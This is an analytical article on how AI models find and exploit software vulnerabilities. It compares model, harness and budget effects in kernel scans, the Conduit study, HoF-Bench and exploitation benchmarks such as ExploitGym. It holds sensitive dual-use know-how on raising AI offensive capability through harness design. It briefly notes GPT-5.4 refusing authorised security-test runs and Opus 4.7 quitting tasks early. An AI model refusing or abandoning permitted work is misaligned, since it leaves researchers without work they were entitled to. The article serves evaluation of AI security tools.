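Torvalds was repeating a claim by Alexei Starovoitov about BPF, the part of Linux that lets programs load small pieces of code into the running kernel. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* quotes his next remark, that "most other areas haven't reached that point yet". Torvalds gave no counts and said the news "sounds lovely if true". LinuxStans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* calls it a promising signal rather than a measured trend.

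The remark is about the backlog, as Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* also concludes. If developers receive 100 reports in a week and fix 120 bugs, the backlog shrinks by 20. If they receive 150 the next week and fix 180, it shrinks by 30, even though people are finding more bugs. AI can help developers write fixes as well as find flaws, so a shrinking backlog may simply mean that developers are fixing bugs faster.

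BPF also had an unusual advantage. According to LinuxStans, the developer Chris Mason had been using AI to review proposed BPF and networking changes for some time. Mistakes caught at that stage never become bug reports. LinuxStans suggests this is one reason BPF got ahead first, though Torvalds did not give this reason.

OpenAI was also still sending its reports gradually, starting with the most serious, so the maintainers had probably not yet received reports of hundreds of the 948 flaws it had found. The rate of new reports in early November therefore depended partly on how quickly OpenAI sent them. During OpenAI's ten-day analysis, kernel developers fixed about six of the 948 flaws a day. At that rate, fixing the other 887 would take nearly five months, although developers might work faster once they had all the reports and patches.

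The number of CVEs fixed in each Linux kernel release was rising around the time of the July scan. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the kernel maintainer who later commented on AISLE's results, published the figures in August. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that the number was about 500 for much of the Linux 6 series, passed 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and exceeded 1,500 with Linux 7.2. It was on course to pass 2,000 with Linux 7.3.

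Those figures include many low-priority flaws, often in obscure drivers, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's totals. They also depend on how many people are searching and with what tools, but they were still rising between the two scans. Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the kernel's networking code, estimated that AI had prompted between a third and a half of 648 recent changes to it, all of them low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications. He wrote that the maintainers were "completely overwhelmed".

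Kernel developers have also reduced the number of flaws by deleting code. Linux 7.3 dropped some old drivers, and one maintainer had his own file-system driver removed because it had little use left except as a target for automated bug checkers.

Later evidence from outside the kernel gives little sign of a general slowdown. By late November, Bugzilla, a program that many projects use to track bugs, had received so many AI-generated security reports that its developers had to stop adding fixes to their next release in order to finish it. In *It's a new world for Bugzilla*, justdave (2026) promised another batch of fixes a few weeks later and hoped the reports might eventually run out.

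## Is the gain due to the model, the harness or the budget?

When a new model finds more flaws than the last one, the people running it have usually changed other things too. OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much on its October scan of the Linux kernel as it did in July. Mozilla searched Firefox with Mythos Preview in a harness that did not exist when Anthropic searched it with Opus 4.6. Some researchers have tried to vary the model, the harness and the budget separately, though mostly with cheaper models than the ones that found the most flaws.

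### Eight possible scans

Suppose an old model in an old harness finds 100 flaws with a budget of $100,000, and a new model in a new harness finds 300 with $200,000. The operators have run only two of the eight possible combinations of model, harness and budget. The most useful one to add is the old model in the new harness with the larger budget, on the same snapshot of the code. If that scan finds 250 flaws, the new model added only 50 of the 200 extra flaws, but if it finds 110, the new model added 190.

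Even that scan covers only one harness. Instructions that a weak model needs may hinder a strong one, so the gap between two models can change with the harness. "The same budget" is also ambiguous. It could mean equal spending, which gives the cheaper model more attempts, or an equal number of attempts, which costs more for the model that reasons at greater length.

### Twenty-four set-ups on one codebase

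*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) compares 24 pairings of a model with a runner, the program that carries out the model's commands. The researchers ran each pairing twice on the same snapshot. Neither works for a company whose models they tested.

The code was an open-source gateway that forwards requests to language models. Galea Curmi and Wilde call it Conduit and withhold its real name because some of its flaws remain unfixed. An open-source scanner, DeepSec, used pattern matching to select about 150 files. Each model reviewed these files in batches and then rechecked its findings in a separate session. The models were instructed to read the code but not run it.

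Other models then reviewed the surviving findings, and a new finding counted only after a test had reproduced it. After merging reports with the same cause, Galea Curmi and Wilde counted 265 distinct security flaws and 511 other defects. Nobody had published the security flaws before the scans, so the models were probably not recalling descriptions of them. Of the security flaws, 91 were rated high or critical, but models tend to overstate severity, and the project's maintainers might dismiss some of the flaws as acceptable risks.

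The table gives averages per run. The false-report rate is the share of a model's surviving security findings that later review rejected or could not confirm.

| Model | Security flaws | False-report rate | Cost per security flaw | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 | 191 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 96 | 8.8% | $0.37 | 101 |
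| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 | 74 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.5 | 16.8% | $0.05 | 133 |
| Composer-2.5 | 91.5 | 11.2% | $0.22 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 13.9% | $1.09 | 129 |
| Grok 4.6 | 80 | 8.6% | $1.52 | 41.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77 | 22.9% | $1.22 | 70.5 |
| Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 | 137.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.5 | 28.4% | $0.99 | 51 |
| Minimax-M3 | 69.5 | 34.5% | $0.28 | 83.5 |
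| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 | 69 | 26.3% | $1.03 | 70 |
| Opus 4.6 | 65 | 20.3% | $1.01 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58 | 30.1% | $0.10 | 43.5 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.5 | 20.7% | $0.23 | 28 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 54 | 33.9% | $0.69 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 50 | 5.5% | $0.50 | 34 |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.5 | 12.0% | $1.17 | 39 |
| Inkling | 49.5 | 27.2% | $0.58 | 62.5 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 46.5 | 12.8% | $2.90 | 42 |
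| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 | 1.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 11.5 | 34.0% | $0.39 | 0.5 |

Price did not reliably predict results. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's small models, found more flaws than Sol at about an eighth of the cost per flaw. These costs include the search and the model's own recheck, but not the later review.

The ranking compares models combined with different harnesses. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, and most of the others in a minimal runner called mini-SWE-agent. The comparison included no Mythos models and none of OpenAI's Cyber models, so it cannot show how far ahead those are.

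No model came close to finding all 265 flaws. GLM-5.3 found the most, 160 over its two runs, and 38 were each found by only one model.

### Did newer models find more?

The runner stayed the same within one family of models, which makes comparing those models fairer. Galea Curmi and Wilde also report how much each model's two runs overlapped, so readers can calculate how many distinct flaws the two runs found in total.

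| Older and newer model | Older, one run | Older, two runs together | Newer, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.3 | 71.5 | 95 | 121 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 | 65 | 83 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.5 | 111 | 95 |
| Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 | 77 | 109 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0423 and 0813 | 69 | 95 | 50 |

The newer model found more vulnerabilities per run in four of the five pairs. But in every pair except the GLM pair, two runs with the older model found more than one run with the newer one. A team that ran its old model once and the new one twice could easily credit the new model with an improvement that came from the extra run.

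A run with GLM-5.3 cost about $105, compared with $71 for GLM-5.1, so part of GLM-5.3's lead could reflect the extra spending. But the larger budget cannot explain all of the lead, because two runs with GLM-5.1 together cost about $142 and still found 26 fewer flaws than an average run with GLM-5.3.

DeepSeek's decline may have more to do with caution than with ability. The newer version's false-report rate was 5.5%, down from 26.3%. It also discarded about 23% of its real findings when it rechecked them, counting security flaws and other defects together. If it had kept them all, it would have averaged about 65 security flaws instead of 50. Galea Curmi and Wilde did not audit the older version in the same way, and it may also have discarded some real flaws.

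Opus 4.8, released between the two Opus models in the table, found 35 flaws in one run and 64 in the other. Its reasoning setting changed between the runs, but Opus 4.6 had the same change and its count only went from 68 to 62. With only two runs per model, such differences could be due to chance.

These results suggest that many new releases bring modest gains on code like Conduit, a small web program. They don't rule out larger gains elsewhere, such as in an operating system, where a model that can follow a long chain of reasoning has more opportunity to do so.

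### Instructions and context

Galea Curmi and Wilde then kept four models fixed and changed the prompt in the harness. The minimal prompt was just a request to find security vulnerabilities. The detailed prompt described how an attacker thinks, listed about 27 types of flaw and explained how to avoid false alarms. A third version added a map of the code, showing which functions call each other and where outside data enters.

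| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

GPT-5.5 found 2.6 times as many flaws as GLM-5.1 with the minimal prompt, but only 1.2 times as many with the detailed one. The measured gap between the two models therefore depended heavily on the prompt.

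Some of this harness effect comes from higher spending. A GLM-5.1 run cost $13 with the minimal prompt and $71 with the detailed one, and Composer's cost tripled, while GPT-5.5's rose by only 9%. The detailed prompt may have helped the weaker models largely by keeping them from ending their runs early.

Galea Curmi and Wilde mainly compare the code map with the minimal prompt. In that comparison, the map nearly doubled Gemma's findings, raised GLM's by 38% and Composer's by 20%, and added nothing for GPT-5.5. But these results combine the effects of the map and the detailed prompt. Compared with the detailed prompt alone, the map helped only Gemma, the weakest of the four models. Stronger models may be able to work out the connections themselves, in which case the map just gives them more to read. The small differences for GPT-5.5 may be due to chance, since with the minimal prompt it found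 88 flaws in one run and 72 in the other.

Changing the runner can affect results far more than changing the prompt. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to construct an input that makes a real program reach a particular point in its code. This skill helps a model trigger flaws, but the model may still be poor at noticing them. Qwen3.7-Max solved 30% of the 60 tasks in Claude Code, 13% in Qwen's own runner and none in a runner called Terminus 2.

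In Claude Code, Qwen3.8-Max raised the score from 30% to 55%, and GLM-5.2 solved 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for GLM-5.1. Kimi K3 scored 35%, the same as its predecessor. But when the researchers set GLM-5.1's reasoning effort to high, it reached 38%, which is most of the improvement seen with GLM-5.2. Each model had only one attempt per task, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence.

### What one scan leaves behind

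In HoF-Bench, Simecek and colleagues tested ten small models on 95 flaws that AISLE's scanner had found. They used the same harness throughout and gave each model four passes. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 across its four passes. The three passes after the first added about 12 to 20 flaws per model, so Luna would have found roughly 45 to 53 in one pass.

If a maintainer scans once with one model and then again with the next release, the new model gets credit for any flaws it finds that the old one could have found in another pass. This would happen often in HoF-Bench, where a model that found a flaw in any of its four passes missed it in at least one other pass 62% of the time.

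A different model also finds different flaws, even if it is no better overall. One pass with each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68 flaws in total, slightly more than four passes with Luna, the strongest of the four. Twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes with Luna cost $128. The forty passes in which the harness first prepared a short security briefing on the code found 84 flaws in total.

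When a new model finds flaws in code that its predecessor has already scanned several times, it may be missing different flaws rather than fewer. To show that the new model is better, its operators would also have to check whether it finds the flaws its predecessor found. Differences in which flaws each system misses may also help explain why AISLE found flaws in curl after Mythos and Codex Security had reported none.

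Additions to the harness made less difference than repetition. The security briefing raised successful detections from 493 to 514 out of a possible 950, but also produced 25% more findings to review. Extra rounds of checking had a similarly small effect.

The real loss from stopping after one scan could be larger or smaller than in HoF-Bench. The harness gave each model the files that contained the flaw, usually about 900 lines, whereas a model searching a whole codebase may never open the right file. Stronger models might find more of the flaws in their first pass, and Simecek and colleagues tested none of the largest ones. Another language model decided which findings matched the flaws, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. In the passes with a briefing, none of the models found 11 of the 95 flaws, though AISLE's own AI system had found all 11.

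### The argument for the system over the model

AISLE argues that the system around a model can matter more than the model. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a trade-off between how well a model reasons about code and how much code it can read within a budget. To test this, AISLE wrote a deliberately simple scanner that sends every file to a small model and has the model review its own findings several times. The scanner can search the code for text but cannot run it.

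The scanner used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, to cover about 7.5 million lines of the FreeBSD operating system's kernel in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the model's own review. AISLE examined the most promising 30 to 40 and reported several bugs. When Fort wrote, a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed one, and FreeBSD was still assessing the severity of another, a memory error about 26 years old. The project cost under $100, including a scan of OpenBSD and tests of six models.

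Five of the six models also found a well-known FreeBSD flaw from Anthropic's work with Mythos Preview in at least two of three attempts. AISLE ran this test only on the file that contained the flaw, but its scanner reads each file separately, so a full scan would have presented the code in the same way. It would also have produced many other reports for people to check.

AISLE's own results show that the model matters too. Fort concedes that the simple scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. On the flaw the scanner detected most reliably, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all three attempts, while the smaller mini and nano versions, run in the same harness, each succeeded once.

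In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that AISLE's full system, which the company sells, matches Mythos at discovering unknown flaws using widely available models, though not at writing exploits or at general reasoning. If so, a good system can make up for a weaker model in finding flaws, but the same system might still find more with a stronger one.

People outside AISLE have had similar results. clearbluejar, a security blogger, tested the company's approach with models that run on a local computer. The main problem was false alarms, but adding a check for whether an attacker could reach the suspected flaw cut them from 30 to 5 without losing the real one. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a workflow in which one agent logs the search and chooses which specialised agent to send next. The workflow's designer used it to reproduce discoveries by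 frontier models and to find new flaws with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1. Both cases show that cheaper models can find some flaws with a good harness, but neither measures how many more a frontier model would have found with the same harness.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) gives the most extreme example. The researchers used several copies of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, to search a 550-line program with nine planted flaws. The full system found all nine. Without the hand-written search patterns, the prepared test inputs and a step that corrected the labels on findings, the model could not trigger any of the flaws and pointed to the right line for only two.

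In this case, the system's conventional software, through its search patterns and prepared inputs, accounted for seven of the nine discoveries. The one credited to the model's reading of the code repeated something another part of the system had already found. Riegler and colleagues had also adjusted the system to these nine flaws over five versions. They argue that a score for a model and its harness together should not count as a measure of the model alone. They explicitly do not claim that systems matter more than models, because they never tried a larger model.

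A project called AgentFlow provides evidence from stronger models. With the same model, different harnesses scored between 20% and 80% on 89 command-line tasks. Those tasks did not involve finding vulnerabilities, but AgentFlow's automatic search for a better harness also led to the discovery of ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser.

### OpenAI's simplified harness

OpenAI has reported evidence that some of the gain is due to the model. In its tests on the Linux kernel, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.5-Cyber at choosing and applying exploitation techniques by itself. According to IT之家, the researchers then removed a layer of technical guidance from GPT-5.6-Cyber's harness, and the newer model still did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber with the more elaborate harness.

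The newer model's advantage on this task was therefore larger than any gain the guidance gave the older one. But the comparison concerns exploiting flaws rather than finding them, and IT之家 gives no scores or budgets. It also doesn't report how GPT-5.6-Cyber performed with the guidance, so we can't tell whether that part of the harness would still help the newer model.

OpenAI sells both models, and its other published comparisons show similar results. OpenAI's *expanding daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat both GPT-5.5-Cyber and Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits.

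AISLE and OpenAI could both be right. A harness can supply knowledge that a weak model lacks, and that help becomes less useful as models improve. This fits the results on Conduit, where the detailed prompt raised GLM-5.1's findings by 134% but GPT-5.5's by only 8%. Other parts of a harness do work that is needed with any model, such as running the program safely or removing duplicates. OpenAI's October kernel scan still divided the work among several groups of agents. According to Help Net Security, the company said the hard part was "determining which findings could be reproduced" and which mattered most, rather than finding candidates.

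### How much can findings rise without a better model?

The Conduit results give a rough estimate of how much a better prompt and a second run can add. GLM-5.1 found 30.5 flaws in an average run with the minimal prompt and 95 in two runs with the detailed one, about three times as many. GPT-5.5 went from 80 to 111, a rise of 39%. These changes can therefore triple a weaker model's findings, but they do much less for a strong one. The gain can be larger still if the original harness barely worked, as with Qwen3.7-Max in Terminus 2.

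Running the same model again adds less. For the older models in the five pairs, a second run raised the total by 28% to 42%. Even if each further doubling of runs added the same percentage, tripling the total would take about 9 to 22 times as many runs. A few extra runs would therefore not normally produce the roughly threefold gain estimated for Firefox between Opus 4.6 in Mozilla's harness and Mythos Preview. But Mozilla described its early work with Opus 4.6 as small in scale, so a much larger search could still account for a good part of the gain.

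OpenAI's kernel scans are easier to assess because it published both budgets. Its July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also in the Conduit study, where a second run raised its total by 26%. At that rate, spending 2.4 times as much on repeated searches of the same kernel code would have raised July's total from 166 flaws to about 220. Without diminishing returns, the total would have been about 390. The larger budget therefore accounts for about 7% to 29% of the increase from 166 to 948. Since the harness was apparently much the same, the newer model is the most likely source of most of the rest, whether it found more flaws or was better at exploiting them.

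## Do tests with known answers show a ceiling?

OpenAI's kernel totals combine two skills, finding flaws and exploiting them. Benchmarks can test each skill separately. Depletion doesn't affect their scores because the flaws stay in the test code after a model finds them.

In most tests with known answers, as in Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, models may have learned about published flaws in training, and no score can pass 100%. These tests often also give the model a description of the flaw.

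### Reproducing, finding and exploiting

*CyberGym* (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities, using 1,507 of them from 188 software projects. The agent receives the code and a written description of a flaw that someone else has already found, and must produce an input that triggers it.

SEC-bench Pro comes closer to measuring discovery. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), agents search complex software at length for vulnerabilities and must demonstrate what they find.

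*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can exploit 898 known flaws from ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn them into an attack that runs code without permission. University researchers designed the test, and AI companies gave feedback and helped run some of the experiments.

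| Published in 2026 | Model | CyberGym (reproducing) | SEC-bench Pro (finding and triggering) | ExploitGym (exploiting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | – | – |
| June | GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 63.1% | 26.0% |
| June | Mythos 5 | 83.8% | – | – |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | 69.8% | 39.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | – | 71.2% | 33.7% |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 79.1% | 30.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | – | 85.4% | 42.4% |
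| November | GPT-5.6-Cyber | – | – | 32.1% |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | – | – | 48.5% |

The June scores for GPT-5.4 and Mythos 5 appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*. Penligent, a security vendor, quoted the July scores from OpenAI's launch figures. The September scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Help Net Security reported the two November scores. OpenAI sells all but one of these models and published most of the scores itself.

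### Small gains at the top of CyberGym

In mid-2025, the best agents solved about 20% of CyberGym. A year later, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 79.0%, 81.8% and 85.6%. The gains of three or four points from one model to the next look like a plateau after the earlier rise.

On any test with a maximum score, gains shrink as scores approach the maximum, even if models keep improving at the same rate. If each new model failed half as often as the one before, scores would rise from 20% to 60%, 80%, 90% and then 95%, and the gains would shrink from 40 points to 5.

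Comparing failures is more informative. GPT-5.4 failed 21.0% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 failed 18.2% and GPT-5.5-Cyber failed 14.4%. GPT-5.5 thus failed 13% fewer tasks than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5-Cyber failed 21% fewer than GPT-5.5. If some of the remaining tasks are faulty or impossible, the highest achievable score is below 100% and the models are even closer to it.

These scores are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.5 could solve nearly every task by late 2025, unless Anthropic allowed the model several attempts per task.

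*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a successor to CyberGym, has 920 tasks in which the agent has to find the flaw, which CyberGym doesn't require, then trigger it and write a patch.

On ExploitBench, another test of exploitation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so the test can't measure any further improvement.

### Did GPT-5.6-Cyber get worse?

GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym in June, and its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored 32.1% in the November comparison. The lower score doesn't establish a decline, because the test had changed. In August, OpenAI reported results from a "new internal implementation" of ExploitGym, which used isolated environments with strict monitoring. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.5-Cyber in that version.

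If the 32.1% comes from the new implementation, GPT-5.5-Cyber must score below 32.1% on it, so its result would have dropped by more than seven points without any change in the model. OpenAI does not explain the difference.

Other scores vary in the same way. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with a two-hour limit, it exploited 120 of the 898 flaws, or 13.4%. OpenAI reported a figure almost twice as high for the same model. The time limit may explain part of the difference, since GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks.

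GPT-5.6 scored 71.2% on SEC-bench Pro in July, or 74.3% with several agents working together, and Sol scored 79.1% in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models.

The scores in the first table therefore don't form a single series. Two models can be compared only when the same publication tested both, as in the pairs below.

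| Test | Published by | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4: 6.0% | GPT-5.5: 13.4% |
| ExploitGym | Wang and colleagues | Opus 4.6: 1.7% | Mythos Preview: 17.5% |
| ExploitGym | OpenAI, September | Mythos 5: 28.4% | Mythos 5.1: 30.4% |
| ExploitGym | OpenAI, September | GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% |
| ExploitGym | OpenAI, November | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 32.1% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% |
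| SEC-bench Pro | OpenAI, September | GPT-5.6 Sol: 79.1% | GPT-6 Astra: 85.4% |

The newer model scores higher in every comparison, but the size of the gain varies widely. Mythos 5.1 scored only two points higher than Mythos 5, so progress can seem to have levelled off if judged by a single release, even while other models keep improving. On SEC-bench Pro, the only test in the table that includes finding vulnerabilities, Astra had about 30% fewer failures than Sol.

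Wang and colleagues also found an exception, in which Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws and the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15. In the logs, the newer model often stopped early after classifying a flaw as not exploitable. Its runs cost an average of $3.40 per task, compared with $21.76 for Opus 4.6, so the result reflects effort at least as much as ability.

The researchers then gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview six hours per task. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits within the first half hour and made almost no progress afterwards, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours. The ceiling Opus 4.6 reached was therefore a limit of that model rather than of the test.

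Nobody knows how high an ExploitGym score can go, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. In May, all the models together had exploited 239 of the flaws, or 27%. By November, OpenAI had reported 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber alone.

### Testing on flaws too recent to remember

Models may have learned about old flaws in training, so OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, all from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%. Sol scored 5.5%, which OpenAI attributes partly to a limit of 300 turns per attempt. With looser limits, Sol reached 11.5%.

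Astra's score was still more than three times Sol's, so better memory of published flaws can't be the whole reason for its lead. But Astra scored 100% on the older test and only 39% on the new one, so the perfect score was a poor guide to its performance on new flaws. Some of the older flaws may have been familiar, or the new ones may be harder. A few may not allow a full attack. With only 20 flaws, the exact percentages are uncertain.

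### FrontierCyber

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, avoids known answers almost entirely. Its FrontierCyber benchmark gives a model an objective on current, real software or hardware, and nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a route to that objective beforehand. The model may have to discover a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular can still score the result automatically by checking whether the model reached the objective.

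Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with Sol on the same snapshot of the benchmark. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra also found and exploited several new vulnerabilities that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, so the results are not fully independent, but they are better evidence than a company's test of its own model.

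The difficulty labels are only predictions, and they didn't match Sol's results, which were equally poor at the first three levels. Astra did better than Sol at all three. Both models always failed at the Elite level, so that result can't show whether Astra, the newer model, came closer to succeeding. It does suggest a limit for now, and Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

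Irregular also gave both models a set of smaller, well-defined exercises. Sol averaged 85% and Astra 100% on those about vulnerability research and exploitation. The gap between the two models therefore looks much smaller on this easy test than on the hard one.

### Exploiting is not finding

Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times and achieved partial control in 29 more cases.

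This was a large improvement in exploitation, but it provides no evidence about discovery, because both models worked on the same flaws, which the weaker model had found. The 181 successes are individual attempts, not distinct vulnerabilities, and the exploits attacked the JavaScript engine running by itself instead of the whole browser.

Another Anthropic test comes closer to measuring discovery. Researchers ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run, from tier 1 for a basic crash to tier 5 for complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 in one. Mythos Preview reached tier 1 or 2 in 595 cases, tier 3 or 4 in a handful, and tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

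At the two lowest tiers, Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many crashes as the older models, with the same number of runs and starting points. That is far less than the 90-fold difference in Firefox exploits, and closer to the rough estimate of a threefold difference in finding Firefox flaws. But Anthropic tested its own models, and one flaw can cause several crashes.

ExploitGym also produced some incidental evidence about discovery. Agents often broke into a program through a different flaw from the one assigned. GPT-5.5 did this 90 times, Mythos Preview 69 and Opus 4.6 21. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby, but sometimes it gave up on the assigned flaw and searched for another. Since the programs were old versions, the agents may have remembered some of these other flaws. GPT-5.5 used more unassigned flaws than Mythos Preview but exploited fewer of the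 assigned ones, so a ranking by exploitation can differ from a ranking by discovery.

In an internal OpenAI test, agents search a project that contains a known vulnerability, but they may also report others. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber both scored higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber. The score depends partly on the quality of the written report, and OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol because its reports were sometimes shorter.

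### A plateau from 7 to 34 billion parameters

Some academic work reports a plateau. In *SAGE*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to label code as safe or vulnerable. They used CodeLlama models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7 to 32 billion. The larger models performed hardly any better than the smaller ones.

The proposed explanation is that a model registers signs of a vulnerability, but much stronger signals about the code's purpose mask them. In the models' deeper layers, the difference between safe and vulnerable code made up less than 5% of the overall signal strength. Shan and colleagues therefore read the vulnerability signal from a middle layer and trained an add-on to amplify it, without changing the model.

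On BigVul, a collection of C and C++ functions, the smallest CodeLlama scored 0.21 after ordinary training, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The add-on raised the score to 0.79. The model must already have held most of the information it needed, so the training method was at least partly responsible for the plateau. On two other collections, the add-on raised the score much less, from 0.12 to 0.24 and from about zero to 0.11.

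The result has little bearing on the scans of 2026. The study compares model sizes within two families from 2023 and 2024, while a new release usually differs from its predecessor in training as well as size. The models also had to label code without running it, whereas an agent can open other files, build the program and test whether a suspected flaw is real. Shan and colleagues extend their argument to the largest commercial models. They found that GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 labelled code poorly, but did not test those models as agents.

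### False alarms in single functions

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, May 2026) tested eight models and reports high rates of false alarms. Six were general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other two belong to the researchers' own company, SuperIntel, and the paper argues for specialised models of that kind.

In the first part of the study, each model judged 150 code samples, about half of them vulnerable. The general models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the safe samples, while SuperIntel's defensive model flagged 9.7%.

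Such rates would make a scanner useless if nobody checked its findings. Suppose 1 function in 100 is vulnerable, and a model catches 90% of the vulnerable functions but also flags 30% of the safe ones. In 10,000 functions, it would report 90 real flaws and 2,970 false ones.

Agentic scans avoid most of these false alarms by running the program. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 65% of all the samples in the study as vulnerable, but all 112 Firefox reports from its predecessor, Opus 4.6, described real bugs. The false alarms matter more for flaws that a crash can't confirm.

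The second part of the study did use agents, which attacked five purpose-built web applications containing 118 flaws without seeing the source code. The general models found only 4% to 8% of the flaws, and 10% to 19% with extra security tools. A harness that set out a professional tester's procedure for each type of flaw raised detection above 50% per type. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three of every five runs, which lowered its score.

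These low scores are evidence that models still missed most flaws of this kind in spring 2026 unless the harness guided them. The scores can't show whether there is a plateau, because Dahiya and colleagues did not compare successive generations of a model.

### Two years of progress on one scale

The broadest survey of the field is *SoK* (November 2026), by Lbath, Suri and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities. They used AI agents to sift more than 50,000 sources, then checked each step of the resulting timeline themselves. The survey rates systems on how much of a task they can do without human help and what share of their results are correct.

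On this scale, discovery has improved steadily. In early 2024, language models mostly carried out single steps that people had specified. By mid-2025, agents could search a given target without help, and bug bounty programmes judged 72% of one system's 886 closed reports to be genuine. In May 2026, Mythos Preview matched an expert's accuracy on code that specialists and fuzzers had examined for years. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed.

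However, the scale can't show whether discovery is levelling off. Lbath and colleagues measure the share of reported flaws that are real because nobody knows how many flaws a system has missed. A new model that found twice as many flaws with the same accuracy would get the same rating as the old one.

They treat benchmarks only as supporting evidence because someone has prepared the targets in advance. Their chart of twelve security benchmarks since 2024 includes only models that set a new record among closed or open-weight models, so it leaves out every release that did not beat the previous record.

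The survey's public records cover real software instead of test tasks. They include 89,749 CVE records for the first ten months of 2026, more than twice the 39,638 for the same months a year earlier. Where the age of the code is known, people reported serious flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Lbath and colleagues see no sign that flaws in that code are running out, but outside the Linux kernel, the age of the flaw is known for only 2% to 3% of records. They also can't say how much of the rise is due to AI, because fewer than 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder.

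## How many vulnerabilities are left, and can they run out?

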